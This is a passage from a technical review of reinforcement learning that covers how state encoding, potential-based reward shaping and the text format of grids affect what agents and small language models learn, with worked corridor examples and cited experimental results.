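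Which frame is easier also depends on the learner. In the grid game used in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022), the artificial agents had an agent-centred view, but human players found that view confusing in pilot tests, so they received a fixed one.

### What normalisation and longer training can fix

Input normalisation removes one kind of difference completely. It subtracts each feature's average μ and divides by its standard deviation σ. If two encodings give the same quantity in different units or from a different zero point, so that x′ = ax + b with a positive, then:

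(x′ − μ′) / σ′ = (x − μ) / σ

The network receives identical numbers either way. In practice, training software often estimates the inputs' average and spread from the agent's own experience, so the inputs still shift early in training. Reda and colleagues trained without normalisation, while Hamilton and colleagues scaled by hand, dividing positions by 100 and doubling velocities. Neither group tested whether normalisation makes the choice of inputs matter less.

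Normalisation doesn't remove a false order or a duplicated channel. Suppose a cell holds a wall (2), a ball (6) or the goal (8) equally often. The normalised codes are about −1.34, 0.27 and 1.07, in the same order and with the same relative spacing. In a linear model with a constant feature, an update that lowers the ball's score by 1 lowers the goal's by 1.32 with the raw codes and by 1.20 with the normalised ones. Six identical dish channels also remain identical after normalisation.

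Longer training helps when it gives the agent evidence against the wrong policy. It closed the gap between the spacecraft's reference frames, but it doesn't always work. The agents in *Solarfox* had already stopped improving, and in the dish task, training for 1.5 billion steps didn't match regret-based training when mazes that separated the two goals were very rare.

Larger networks might help more. Charniak concedes that a much larger network with far more training could probably learn to use the goal's position in absolute coordinates, and Ye and colleagues cite evidence that larger networks generalise better in similar games. Neither tested larger networks with different encodings. Extra size isn't always enough, since a twelve-layer network fitted Yang and colleagues' zigzag values no better than a four-layer one.

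### How far the sceptic is right

Few dispute that the encoding affects how fast an agent learns. Encodings that carry the same information can require different amounts of training, although a network quickly learns a simple conversion between them.

In the continuous-control experiments, encoding the same information differently rarely changed the agents' final scores on the situations used in training. Adding or removing inputs caused the larger losses. But the spacecraft's count shows that an ordinary training run can fail to find a policy even when the encoding still allows it.

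It is harder to judge whether the encoding changes how agents behave, because the two locomotion studies didn't measure this. The spacecraft flights show that agents with similar scores can behave very differently, but no experiment here shows that re-encoding the same information, by itself, changes an agent's gait or route. Testing this would only require recording agents that earn equal reward under encodings that can be converted into each other, with enough random seeds to separate the encoding's effect from chance.

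The encoding changes what agents learn as well as how fast, and the difference shows in new situations. Agents that performed equally well in training later succeeded or failed depending on the frame of reference in which they saw the game. This evidence comes from modest networks trained on small grids and arcade games. The tests used unfamiliar levels or deliberately broke a regularity that had held in training, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

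## How does reward shaping interact with the representation?

Designers often change the reward as well as the encoding. If the only reward comes at the goal, an agent may wander for a long time before it learns anything, so the designer adds smaller rewards along the way, a technique called reward shaping. One form of it provably leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but its effect on learning still depends on how the agent represents its state.

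### A bonus that creates a loop

An agent moves left or right along a corridor of five cells. Entering cell 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 0.3 for every step to the right.

In cell 4, stepping into the goal now earns 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. The agent could instead step back to cell 3, return to cell 4 for another bonus, and repeat this forever:

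0.9 × 0.3 + 0.9³ × 0.3 + 0.9⁵ × 0.3 + … = 0.27 / 0.19 ≈ 1.42

In a well-known case from the 1990s, an agent that was supposed to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal rode in a loop instead and kept collecting its shaping reward. Looping earned more reward than reaching the goal, so the best policy under the shaped reward never finished the task.

One solution is to take the bonus back when the agent retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general form. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

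F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of N moves, the discounted shaping rewards add up to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so shaping lowers every policy's average return by the same amount and leaves the policies' ranking unchanged.

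For example, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal. An agent that walks from cell 1 straight to the goal receives shaping rewards of 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, which total 4 after discounting. An agent that stays in cell 1 forever receives 0.4 per step, which also totals 4 after discounting. The agent that walks still does better, because it also collects the reward of 1 at the goal.

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that a shaping reward without this form may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to such rewards. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had established a similar result in 1975, and later work extended it to potentials that change over time. Wiewiora et al. (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the method to potentials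 that depend on the action as well as the state, so the designer can hint at which action to take.

### Shaping cannot supply a missing observation

The cancellation doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so it applies to policies with memory, policies computed by tiny networks, and policies that receive the same observation in different states (aliasing). The potential can even use information that the agent never receives.

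This also limits what shaping can do. The agent in the earlier example does best to stay put because it can't tell which side has the goal and which has the trap. If a designer who knows where the goal is uses a potential that rewards steps towards it, the returns of going left, going right and staying put all fall by the same amount, so staying put remains best. The agent can't see why the shaping reward for going left varies from episode to episode, so the shaping mostly adds noise.

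### What the proof doesn't cover

The proof compares the returns of finished policies and doesn't cover how the agent learns them. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a terrible potential can slow convergence and waste exploration, although the best policy stays the same.

The proof also requires that the final potential is zero or that the episode never ends. Suppose the designer of the five-cell corridor gives cell 4 a potential of 5 and stops every episode after ten moves. An agent that waits in cell 4 until time runs out keeps a leftover shaping reward of 0.9¹⁰ × 5 ≈ 1.74, which is more than the 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 it would earn by walking from cell 1 to the goal. Setting the potential to zero at the cut-off removes the problem, as does the correction for time limits that Pardo and colleagues recommend.

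Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, calculated how long an episode must be for the leftover not to matter. The best policy stays best if the number of steps H satisfies:

H > log_γ [ gap / (Φ_max + R_max / (1 − γ)) ]

Here "gap" is the difference in average return between the best and second-best policies, and Φ_max and R_max are the largest potential and reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a gap of 0.01 and maximums of 1, the formula requires about 918 steps. A smaller gap makes the leftover more likely to change which policy is best.

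According to the Brown University slides, designers sometimes leave out the discount and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The terms then no longer cancel completely, so each state the agent passes through adds a reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s), discounted by when the agent gets there. If potentials are positive and highest near the goal, this slightly rewards the agent for lingering there. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the agent gets a small penalty for being far away, which usually does less harm.

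The proof doesn't determine what the agent will do in new situations. If going to the cheese and going to the dish earned equal returns before shaping, they still do afterwards. Shaping could affect which one the agent learns to do, because it changes what the agent experiences and learns early in training.

### The learner has to fit V − Φ

Shaping also changes the values that the agent must learn. A situation worth V in the original task is worth V − Φ in the shaped task. Whether V − Φ is easier to learn than V depends on the features.

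Suppose the agent in the five-cell corridor predicts value as a linear function of its position. It knows where each move leads, and it picks the move with the highest reward plus discounted predicted value. Training fits the function to the correct values as closely as possible, giving cells 1 to 4 equal weight.

Without shaping, the correct values are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. These lie almost on a line, so the fit is within 0.005 of each value and the agent always moves right.

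If Φ equals the correct values, V − Φ is zero in every cell, so a line with zero weights fits it exactly. The shaped reward is 0 for each step right and negative for each step left. For example, a step left from cell 3 gives 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. The agent can therefore choose correctly from the next reward alone, before it has learned any values.

Suppose the designer puts a landmark in cell 2 and sets the potential Φ to 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The agent effectively acts on the sum of its line and Φ, because the shaping reward includes the potential of the next cell.

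| Cell | Correct value without shaping | Correct value with shaping | Best straight line | Line plus potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 (landmark) | 0.81 | −0.19 | 0.51 | 1.51 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

To cancel the potential, the learned value would have to drop sharply at cell 2, which a straight line can't do. In cell 3, the agent compares 0.9 × 1.51 = 1.36 on the left with 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81 on the right, so it goes back to the landmark. In cell 2 it prefers cell 3, so it moves between the two forever, although the proof shows that going to the goal is still the best policy. Refitting the line to the values of this looping policy doesn't break the loop.

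With one-hot cells, the learned value could drop at cell 2 and the agent would walk to the goal. The same potential can therefore be harmless or ruinous depending on the encoding. The algorithm matters too. If the agent learned a separate line for each action and tried both actions equally often in every cell, the potential would cause the same error in both lines and would not affect the agent's choice.

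A potential can also make up for weak features. If the correct values contain a sharp dip that the features can't express, a potential with the same dip leaves only a smooth remainder for the agent to learn. Neural networks tend to fit smooth functions first, so a well-chosen potential could speed up their learning, and a jagged one could slow it down.

### Shaping as a choice of initial values

For an agent that stores its values in a table, potential-based shaping does nothing that a different starting table couldn't do. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learning agents. One starts from a table Q₀ and receives shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping rewards but starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Before any learning, the shaped agent's error after a move is:

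r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q₀(s′, a′) − Q₀(s, a)

The other agent's error is:

r + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are equal, so both agents change their tables by the same amount. The same reasoning applies to every later move if the two agents have the same experiences. Their tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most exploration rules depend only on the differences between action values, so under these rules the agents behave identically. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, and to other methods that learn from their own later estimates.

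He therefore advises designers who use a table to set the initial values instead of shaping the reward. He says a continuous potential might still help an agent with "a restricted representation of state", but leaves that case to future research.

In a linear model, the equivalence still holds if the features can express Φ exactly, because the designer can add the right amount to each starting weight. In the corridor, a value function that is linear in position can't express a spike at cell 2, so no starting weights match the landmark potential. A designer could train a neural network to output Φ before reinforcement learning begins, but this would change the learned representation and therefore how far each later update spreads. Updates for other states could also overwrite the starting values, whereas a shaping reward applies Φ again at every step.

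Policy-gradient methods have a similar equivalence. Canonaco and colleagues show that shaping has the same effect on the average update as subtracting Φ(s) from the return. PPO already subtracts a learned value to get the advantage. If that value were exact, the potential would cancel, since (Q − Φ) − (V − Φ) = Q − V. Potential-based shaping can therefore only help PPO while its value estimates are wrong, whether temporarily or because the features keep them wrong.

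### Step penalties and goal-only rewards

A designer can express "reach the goal quickly" as a reward of 1 at the goal or as a small penalty for every step. With discounting, these can be the same task. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and every cell has a potential of 1 except the goal, which has a potential of 0. An ordinary move then has a shaping reward of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and the move into the goal has a total reward of 1 − 1 = 0. Shaping has replaced the goal reward with a step penalty and lowered every policy's return by exactly 1, so the policies' ranking is unchanged.

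Wiewiora's result implies that the two versions differ only in their starting values. A table initialized to zero starts too low with goal rewards, because the true values are positive, and too high with step penalties, because they are negative.

In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) studied how long Q-learning takes to find a goal for the first time. "Representation" in their title refers to the reward structure, not the state encoding. Earlier researchers had concluded that, without extensions to the algorithm, an agent with no prior knowledge could need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Koenig and Simmons proved that penalising each action, or changing the initial values, is enough to make the problem tractable.

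A simple corridor shows how (this example is not theirs). Moving right advances the agent one cell, moving left sends it back to the start, and the goal is ten moves away. If only the goal gives a reward and the value table starts at zero, every update before the first success leaves the values at zero. The agent therefore picks at random and needs ten moves to the right in a row, which takes 2,046 moves on average. With a step penalty, the value of any action the agent has tried falls below zero, while untried actions stay at zero. The agent therefore soon tries moving right in each cell where it has moved left.

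The two rewards also produce different behaviour early in training. With goal-only rewards, the agent at first neither seeks nor avoids anything. After its first success, it begins to seek the cells next to the goal, and this preference gradually spreads to cells farther from the goal. With step penalties, the agent begins by avoiding whatever it has already tried. It may turn away from a harmless corner only because it has been there often, which an observer could mistake for a learned dislike of the corner.

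This kind of exploration relies on untried actions keeping their high values, but an encoding with overlapping features can lower them. In the ten-cell corridor from earlier, where the only feature was position divided by ten, a penalised visit to cell 3 lowers the value of cell 9 three times as much as the value of cell 3. The agent would then head back towards the start, away from the cells it had never visited. With a one-hot encoding, the visit to cell 3 would not change the value of cell 9.

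Step penalties and goal rewards can also lead to different plans when there is danger. *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2002) considers tasks with traps, such as a staircase for an indoor robot, in which reaching the goal matters more than speed. It shows that step penalties without discounting guarantee that the best plan reaches the goal, if some plan can. With discounting, neither step penalties nor goal rewards guarantee this.

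Suppose a safe route reaches the goal in six moves, while a risky one reaches it in one move with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves the agent stuck permanently.

| Reward | Safe route | Risky route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, discount 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.60 | risky |
| −1 per step, discount 0.9 | −4.69 | −4.60 | risky |
| −1 per step, no discount | −6 | −∞ | safe |

Discounting caps the total penalty for being stuck forever at 10, so the gamble is worthwhile if the detour is long enough. Without discounting, the total penalty has no limit. If falling into the trap ends the episode, however, an undiscounted step penalty gives the agent a reason to seek a nearby trap, since falling in takes one step and walking to the goal takes six.

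### Potentials from a coarser map

The ideal potential is the correct value function, but a designer who already had it wouldn't need to train an agent. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) approximates it by solving a simplified version of the task. For a robot in a building, the simplified version might keep only the rooms and the doors between them. Each detailed state maps to a room, and the room's value in the simplified task becomes the potential of every state in it. The designer can use several such versions, from coarse to fine, with each guiding the next.

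Suppose three rooms in a row have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, with the goal in the last room and a discount factor of 0.9. A step within the first room has a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081. Stepping into the second room gives 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and stepping back gives 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. The agent therefore gets a small penalty for staying in the first room, none for moving to the second, and a larger one for going back. The potential is the same throughout a room, so it doesn't indicate which direction leads to the next door.

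Cipollone and colleagues deliberately keep the final potential rather than setting it to zero. If the only true reward is at the goal, a final potential of zero gives every failed episode from the same start the same return, so the agent can't tell from the returns which failures came close. Keeping the final potential gives the agent a lasting incentive to move towards promising rooms, but can also change which policy is best.

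Cipollone and colleagues solve this by training two learners on the same experience. One receives the shaped reward and chooses the actions, while the other receives only the original reward and produces the final policy. With an algorithm such as Q-learning, which can learn from another policy's actions, the second learner still converges on the best policy for the original task. They report that the method needed significantly less experience, and that errors in the simplified task reduced performance only a little.

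Canonaco and colleagues found that the second learner is unnecessary in many cases. They proved that in tasks where the agent only has to reach a goal, shaping preserves the ranking of all policies that reach it within the time limit. A policy that stops just short shouldn't score higher than one that reaches the goal, as long as no potential exceeds the goal reward of 1, because its leftover shaping reward after H steps is at most γᴴ, while reaching the goal on the last step earns γᴴ⁻¹. In a grid of eight rooms, Q-learning with direct shaping did better than the two-learner method, which also needs twice as many updates.

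Canonaco and colleagues also tested shaping from an abstraction on three Atari games, *Freeway*, *Q\*Bert* and *Venture*. With this shaping, DQN agents with fully connected networks performed as well as or better than agents with convolutional networks. This kind of shaping can apparently make up for some of what a network's design lacks, at least when a person can describe a useful simple version of the game.

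### When the coarse map merges states that matter

A coarse representation treats some different situations as the same. In Suau's Key2Door task, the agent has to step left for the key before it walks right to the door. If the simplified task keeps the agent's location but not whether it has the key, reaching the door is worth 1 either way. With a discount factor of 0.9, the potential then rises from 0.59 in cell 1 to 1 in cell 6. From the starting cell, stepping left to the key has a shaping reward of −0.12 and stepping right towards the door has a shaping reward of 0, so the shaping steers an untrained agent away from the key.

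More training can correct this, because the agent still observes whether it has the key. If the final potential is zero, fetching the key is still the best policy, and the agent can learn values that offset the misleading shaping rewards. Leaving the key out of the agent's observations would instead create aliasing, which training can't fix for a memoryless agent. Canonaco and colleagues point out that merging states usually leaves the agent with only part of the information it needs, so methods that solve the coarse task directly may perform poorly if they ignore this. Simplifying the potential is therefore safer than simplifying the observation.

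The correction can still be slow, and it requires features that separate the merged states. A learner whose value function gave little weight to the key would keep following the potential towards the door, much as the straight-line learner kept returning to its landmark. Cipollone and colleagues also require the simple task to have exactly the same goals as the real one. Leaving the key out of the simple task breaks this condition, because reaching the door in the real task does not always earn a reward.

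### Searching for observations and rewards together

If the best potential depends on the features, it makes sense to design them together. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) automates this with a system called LIMEN. A language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) writes two short programs, one that turns the simulator's raw state into the agent's observation and one that computes the reward. LIMEN trains PPO agents on each pair with three random seeds and measures how often they succeed. It then prompts the language model to improve the pair, given earlier programs, their scores and any errors. One search tries 30 pairs and costs about $3 to $11 in language-model fees. To keep the search varied, LIMEN stores the best pair for each combination of observation size and reward complexity.

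The three grid tasks were picking up an object, placing one object next to another, and a multi-step version across four rooms. In one of the two robot tasks, a four-legged robot had to withstand pushes, and in the other, an arm had to follow a moving target. Jaswal and colleagues compared the full search with searches that changed only the observation or only the reward, then retrained the best result of each with ten new seeds.

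The joint search, which changed both rewards and observations, reached success rates of 99%, 99% and 85% on the grid tasks, 48% on the pushed robot and 45% on the arm. Searching only for rewards gave 19% on the placing task and 1% on the four-room task. Searching only for observations gave 100% on the easiest grid task but 0% on the arm. (The paper's later analysis gives slightly different rates for some of these, but the pattern is the same.) Only the joint search avoided near-total failure on every task, but it wasn't always the best. On the arm, changing only the reward gave 70%. Jaswal and colleagues suspect that the joint search did worse there because it made the arm's observation too complicated.

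The failures of reward-only search on the grids fit the V − Φ argument. The reward program for the placing task gave the agent reward for approaching the object, then for approaching the target once it held the object. The default observation shows a 7 × 7 patch of grid around the agent, with no distances or directions. The reward therefore depended on changes in quantities that the agent had to infer, and couldn't infer when the object was out of view. The joint search added those quantities and an indicator of the current task phase to the observation, which gave the value function inputs that closely matched the reward.

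However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding, because the new observation programs scan the whole grid for the object and give the agent information that the default view can hide. Some of the improvement probably comes from seeing further. The search is also unreliable on the hardest grid task. Of five separate searches, two found pairs with success rates of 76% and 69%, and the other three stayed below 10%.

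The reward program found for the easiest task, picking up a pyramid, gives 10 for the pickup, half a point for each cell of progress towards the pyramid, and 1 for every step on which the agent faces it. Jaswal and colleagues write that this preserves the correct policy, but the facing bonus isn't potential-based, because no later penalty cancels it. With their discount factor of 0.99, facing the pyramid for eleven steps earns more than picking it up. An agent that maximised this reward would stand and look at the pyramid for most of its 80 steps, then pick it up at the end. The trained agents picked it up 99% of the time, but that success rate doesn't show whether they did so at once or waited. Recordings of the agents would show which they did.

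### How language models get rewards wrong

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) kept the observation fixed and examined what goes wrong when a language model writes the shaping reward. They trained PPO agents on nine MiniGrid tasks with rewards written by Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents observed the standard integer codes divided by ten.

One common failure was a small reward on every step that outweighed the reward for completing the task. In a task where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, one program gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, 0.02 per step can add up to 2, while MiniGrid's own reward for success is at most 1. The other common failure was misunderstanding the environment, such as confusing the numbers that stand for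 different actions. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to help.

Wang and colleagues then let the language model revise its program up to three times. After each short training run, the model received the results, along with a warning if they matched a known failure, such as high reward with low success.

| Task | No shaping | One attempt | With revisions | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
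| Key, door and goal (8 × 8) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Key in a corridor of rooms | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Crossing a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Shaping helped most where the task had clear steps to reward. On the lava and four-room tasks, agents did best without shaping.

It is less clear whether the revisions caused the gains. The version with revisions also received general advice about common failures. When Wang and colleagues kept that advice but removed the specific warnings, the first two tasks still reached 87.6% and 70.7%. They also tested three language models on two tasks, comparing a single attempt against one followed by revisions, with the same advice and a complete description of the environment in both cases. The differences ranged from −5.6 to +15.7 percentage points, and none was statistically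 significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A complete description also eliminated the basic errors about actions and data fields. Giving the language model a clear description of the environment may therefore matter as much as letting it debug.

These reward programs can also store information that the agent doesn't have. A program may record that it has already given the bonus for picking up the key, so that the agent can't keep earning it by dropping the key and picking it up again. But unless the agent also has some record of the earlier pickup, this creates aliasing, because the same observation and action can earn a bonus on one occasion and nothing on another. Wang and colleagues didn't vary the agent's encoding, so their results don't show how much this aliasing matters.

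### Does shaping towards a landmark teach the agent to seek the landmark?

Suppose a flag stands near the goal throughout training, and the designer rewards the agent for approaching the flag. If someone later moves the flag, the agent might follow it.

This would be unsurprising if the bonus isn't potential-based, because an agent that gets a bonus each time it reaches the flag, with no later deduction to offset it, has been trained to go there. Other kinds of behaviour can earn bonuses too. For example, some language models receive extra reward for describing a grid correctly, as the next section explains.

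The answer is less obvious when the potential peaks at the flag. The agent gains shaping reward when it reaches the flag and loses it when it leaves, so the flag adds no net reward. Once a table-based agent has learned the correct values, it has exactly the same preferences between actions as an agent trained without shaping. On this argument, the flag should be no more attractive than any other object that was always near the goal.

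Real agents may not behave this way, for two reasons. First, the agent gets the reward for approaching the flag before it learns about the penalty for leaving, so it may seek the flag early in training. Brown and Young found that early preferences persisted through later training and could block learning about new features. If something similar happens here, an agent that first learned to walk to the flag might never learn much about the goal. Second, the agent's features may be unable to cancel the potential, as in the corridor where the straight-line learner kept returning to the landmark in cell 2.

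None of the shaping studies described here moved a landmark after training, so they don't test this directly. The cheese-and-dish experiments come closest, but their reward never favoured approaching the dish.

A direct test could train three groups of agents in the same mazes, one with a potential that peaks at the dish, one with a bonus for each approach to the dish, and one with no shaping. Once all three groups earned equal returns from the cheese, the experimenter would remove the shaping and separate the cheese from the dish. Running the test with one dish channel and again with six would show whether the encoding strengthens the effect of shaping.

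## Does the way a grid is written as text change what a language model learns from reward?

Most of the agents described so far started with random weights, so they had no learned associations with their inputs before training. A language model can also act in a grid by reading the board as text and writing its next move. It has already been trained on a vast amount of other text, so it may have associations with the letters or words on the board before it receives any reward.

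In the clearest experiments, small models were usually more successful after training on reward when a line of coordinates was added to the board of symbols, although the board already contained the same information. Researchers have barely tested whether the format also changes what a model seeks or avoids. Much of the related research gives models written instructions and keeps their weights fixed, so it can show how a model reads a grid but not what it would learn from reward.

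### How a grid becomes tokens

A tokeniser is a program that splits text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary includes many strings that are common in ordinary text, so a run of dots or hash signs can become a single token. A grid cell therefore does not always get its own token.

In *Stuck in the Matrix*, Bai, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined how OpenAI's tokeniser splits grids of dots. When the dots were separated by spaces, each became its own token. Without spaces, a single token could cover up to 32 dots, although the tokeniser often split shorter runs into two tokens.

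When tokens cover several cells, a change in one cell can alter the encoding of its neighbours. If a player replaces one hash sign in a row of six, the tokeniser may split the whole row differently, so two nearly identical rows may share few tokens. The MiniGrid agents with a separate code for each combination of object and colour had a similar problem.

Text also turns a two-dimensional grid into a single sequence of tokens. If a board is six cells wide, with one token per cell and one per line break, the cell to the right is one token away and the cell below is seven tokens away. On a board fifteen cells wide, the cell below is sixteen tokens away. A convolutional filter covers both neighbours at once, whereas a language model has to identify which earlier token is above the current one.

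Bai and colleagues prompted GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to do reading tasks. When the models searched a grid of letters for a word, they did best on words that ran from left to right and worst on words that ran from bottom to top. Token distance and the rarity of upward writing in ordinary text may both contribute to this difference.

Giving each cell its own token isn't always best. When the models had to name the quarter of the grid that contained an X, they did better without spaces between the dots. Bai and colleagues suggest that merging the dots into fewer tokens left less to count and made the X stand out. Newer models may read all these formats better.

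### A Sokoban board in symbols and coordinates

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, a paper revised in 2026, trained small language models on Sokoban. In this puzzle, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. Here is a board in their format, with `P` for the player, `X` for the box, `O` for the target, `#` for walls and `_` for empty floor:

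```
######
#___O#
#____#
###X_#
###P_#
######
```

The coordinates give the row and then the column, counting from zero at the top left:

```
player (4,3)   box (3,3)   target (1,4)
```

The solution is up, up, left, up, right. The coordinates show directly that the player and the box are in the same column and in neighbouring rows. To get this from the symbols, the model has to match positions across two lines of text.

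Chen and colleagues kept the board of symbols and added the coordinates below it, because the coordinates leave out the walls. Everything in the added line can be worked out from the board, so the experiment tests encoding better than one where new inputs bring new information, although the model receives the same facts twice.

To measure how familiar the boards were to a model, they used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of N tokens, then:

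perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with about 1.5 billion weights, had a perplexity of about 164 on Sokoban and about 187 on FrozenLake, where the player crosses slippery ice to a goal while avoiding holes. Its perplexity was between 6 and 12 on ALFWorld and WebShop, which describe household and shopping tasks in ordinary language. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/7 would have a perplexity of 7. Guessing evenly among the seven possible values of a Sokoban cell would therefore give a perplexity of 7 if each cell were one token. A FrozenLake cell has six possible values.

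Adding coordinates lowered perplexity to about 20 on Sokoban and 15 on FrozenLake. Some of this drop may only be due to the wording of the extra line, which repeats from board to board and is easy to predict. Chen and colleagues treat perplexity as a rough measure of how familiar the text is to the model, not of how hard the puzzle is.

### What the models learned from reward

The main experiments used PPO for 1,000 training steps. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-1.5B solved a puzzle in one attempt and how often at least one of eight attempts succeeded.

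| Training and format | Sokoban, one attempt | Sokoban, eight attempts | FrozenLake, one attempt | FrozenLake, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, symbols | 16.3% | 47.3% | 17.2% | 49.2% |
| Reward, symbols | 25.6% | 34.0% | 22.1% | 30.7% |
| Reward, symbols and coordinates | 52.7% | 53.9% | 27.6% | 34.8% |
| State prediction, then reward, symbols and coordinates | 59.8% | 69.5% | 70.9% | 75.0% |

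When the grid was written as symbols, ordinary training made the model more likely to succeed on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in eight attempts. The trained model varied its play less, so extra attempts helped it less. On Sokoban, the gain from seven more attempts fell from 31 percentage points to about 8. Chen and colleagues call this exploration collapse. On ALFWorld and WebShop, success rose on both measures.

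The coordinates didn't help the untrained 1.5B model, which solved 15.7% of Sokoban puzzles with them and 16.3% without. After training on the same reward, the model with coordinates scored 27 points higher. The format therefore affected what the model learned from reward. Longer training might have narrowed the gap, but success over eight attempts had been falling with symbols alone, so the model was finding fewer new solutions to learn from.

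The effect was even larger with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. The trained model solved no Sokoban puzzles with symbols alone and 40.5% with coordinates.

To test whether the familiar wording was enough, Chen and colleagues kept the coordinate sentence but filled it with random positions at every step. Success stayed low and fluctuated, so the model needed correct positions as well as the wording. However, the random coordinates contradicted the board, which could confuse a model more than no coordinates at all. An extra line of harmless text would have tested the wording more fairly.

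Coordinates usually helped the other models too. These figures are for single attempts after training on reward, first with symbols alone and then with coordinates added. The Sudoku boards were 4 × 4.

| Model | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16.9% → 20.4% | 22.8% → 24.2% | 0.0% → 4.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 21.2% → 31.6% | 10.8% → 19.3% | 0.1% → 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.6% → 52.7% | 22.1% → 27.6% | 0.0% → 39.1% |
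| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4% → 26.2% | 7.6% → 24.7% | 0.0% → 24.1% |

The exception is Qwen2.5-3B on Sokoban, where coordinates lowered success from 31.4% to 26.2%, and from 35.5% to 27.7% over eight attempts. Chen and colleagues nevertheless write that coordinates improved on ordinary training for every model, and they don't explain this case. The 3B model was the only one that had not been tuned to follow instructions, which may have mattered. The drop could also be due to chance, because each figure comes from a single training run. The small gains elsewhere in the table also come from single runs, but chance is a poor explanation for success rising in eleven of twelve comparisons.

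### Learning to predict the board before learning from reward

The method in the last row of the first table adds a training stage before reinforcement learning. The untrained model plays the game, and at each step it writes the current board, a plan, the board it expects next and its moves. Chen and colleagues replace its descriptions of both boards with the true ones from the simulator, then train the model to reproduce the corrected text. Reinforcement learning starts from the resulting weights.

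The prediction stage at first made the 1.5B model worse at Sokoban, cutting single-attempt success from 15.7% to 8.3%. The benefit appeared only after training on reward, when success reached 59.8%, compared with 52.7% for coordinates without the prediction stage. When the model learned from its own uncorrected descriptions, success reached only 39.2%, which was worse than using coordinates and skipping the stage.

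The prediction stage also helped without coordinates, raising success on the symbol boards from 25.6% to 36.3%, so coordinates and state prediction each helped on their own. The model still predicted the next board correctly only 31.9% of the time after the first stage and about 47% of the time later in training.

In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) found a similar delayed effect in models that type computer commands. They fine-tuned one 4-billion-weight model to imitate expert commands and another to predict the computer's responses as well. The first solved 4.5% of the test tasks in a single attempt, and the second solved 4.4%. After identical training with GRPO, they solved 5.6% and 7.2% respectively. A larger model gained on repeated attempts but lost a little on single ones. These tasks have no grid, but the results show that learning to predict observations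 can affect later learning from reward without improving performance first.

### Paying a model to describe the board

Another way to teach a model about its environment is to reward accurate descriptions during reinforcement learning. In a method called VAGEN, the model describes the current state and predicts the next one, and it receives a reward for accuracy in addition to the task reward. Chen and colleagues reimplemented VAGEN with the same coordinates and training budget as their own method.

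| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one attempt | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, task reward only | 52.7% | 27.6% | 39.1% |
| Coordinates, plus reward for descriptions | 44.5% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Coordinates, with state prediction learned first | 59.8% | 70.9% | 59.6% |

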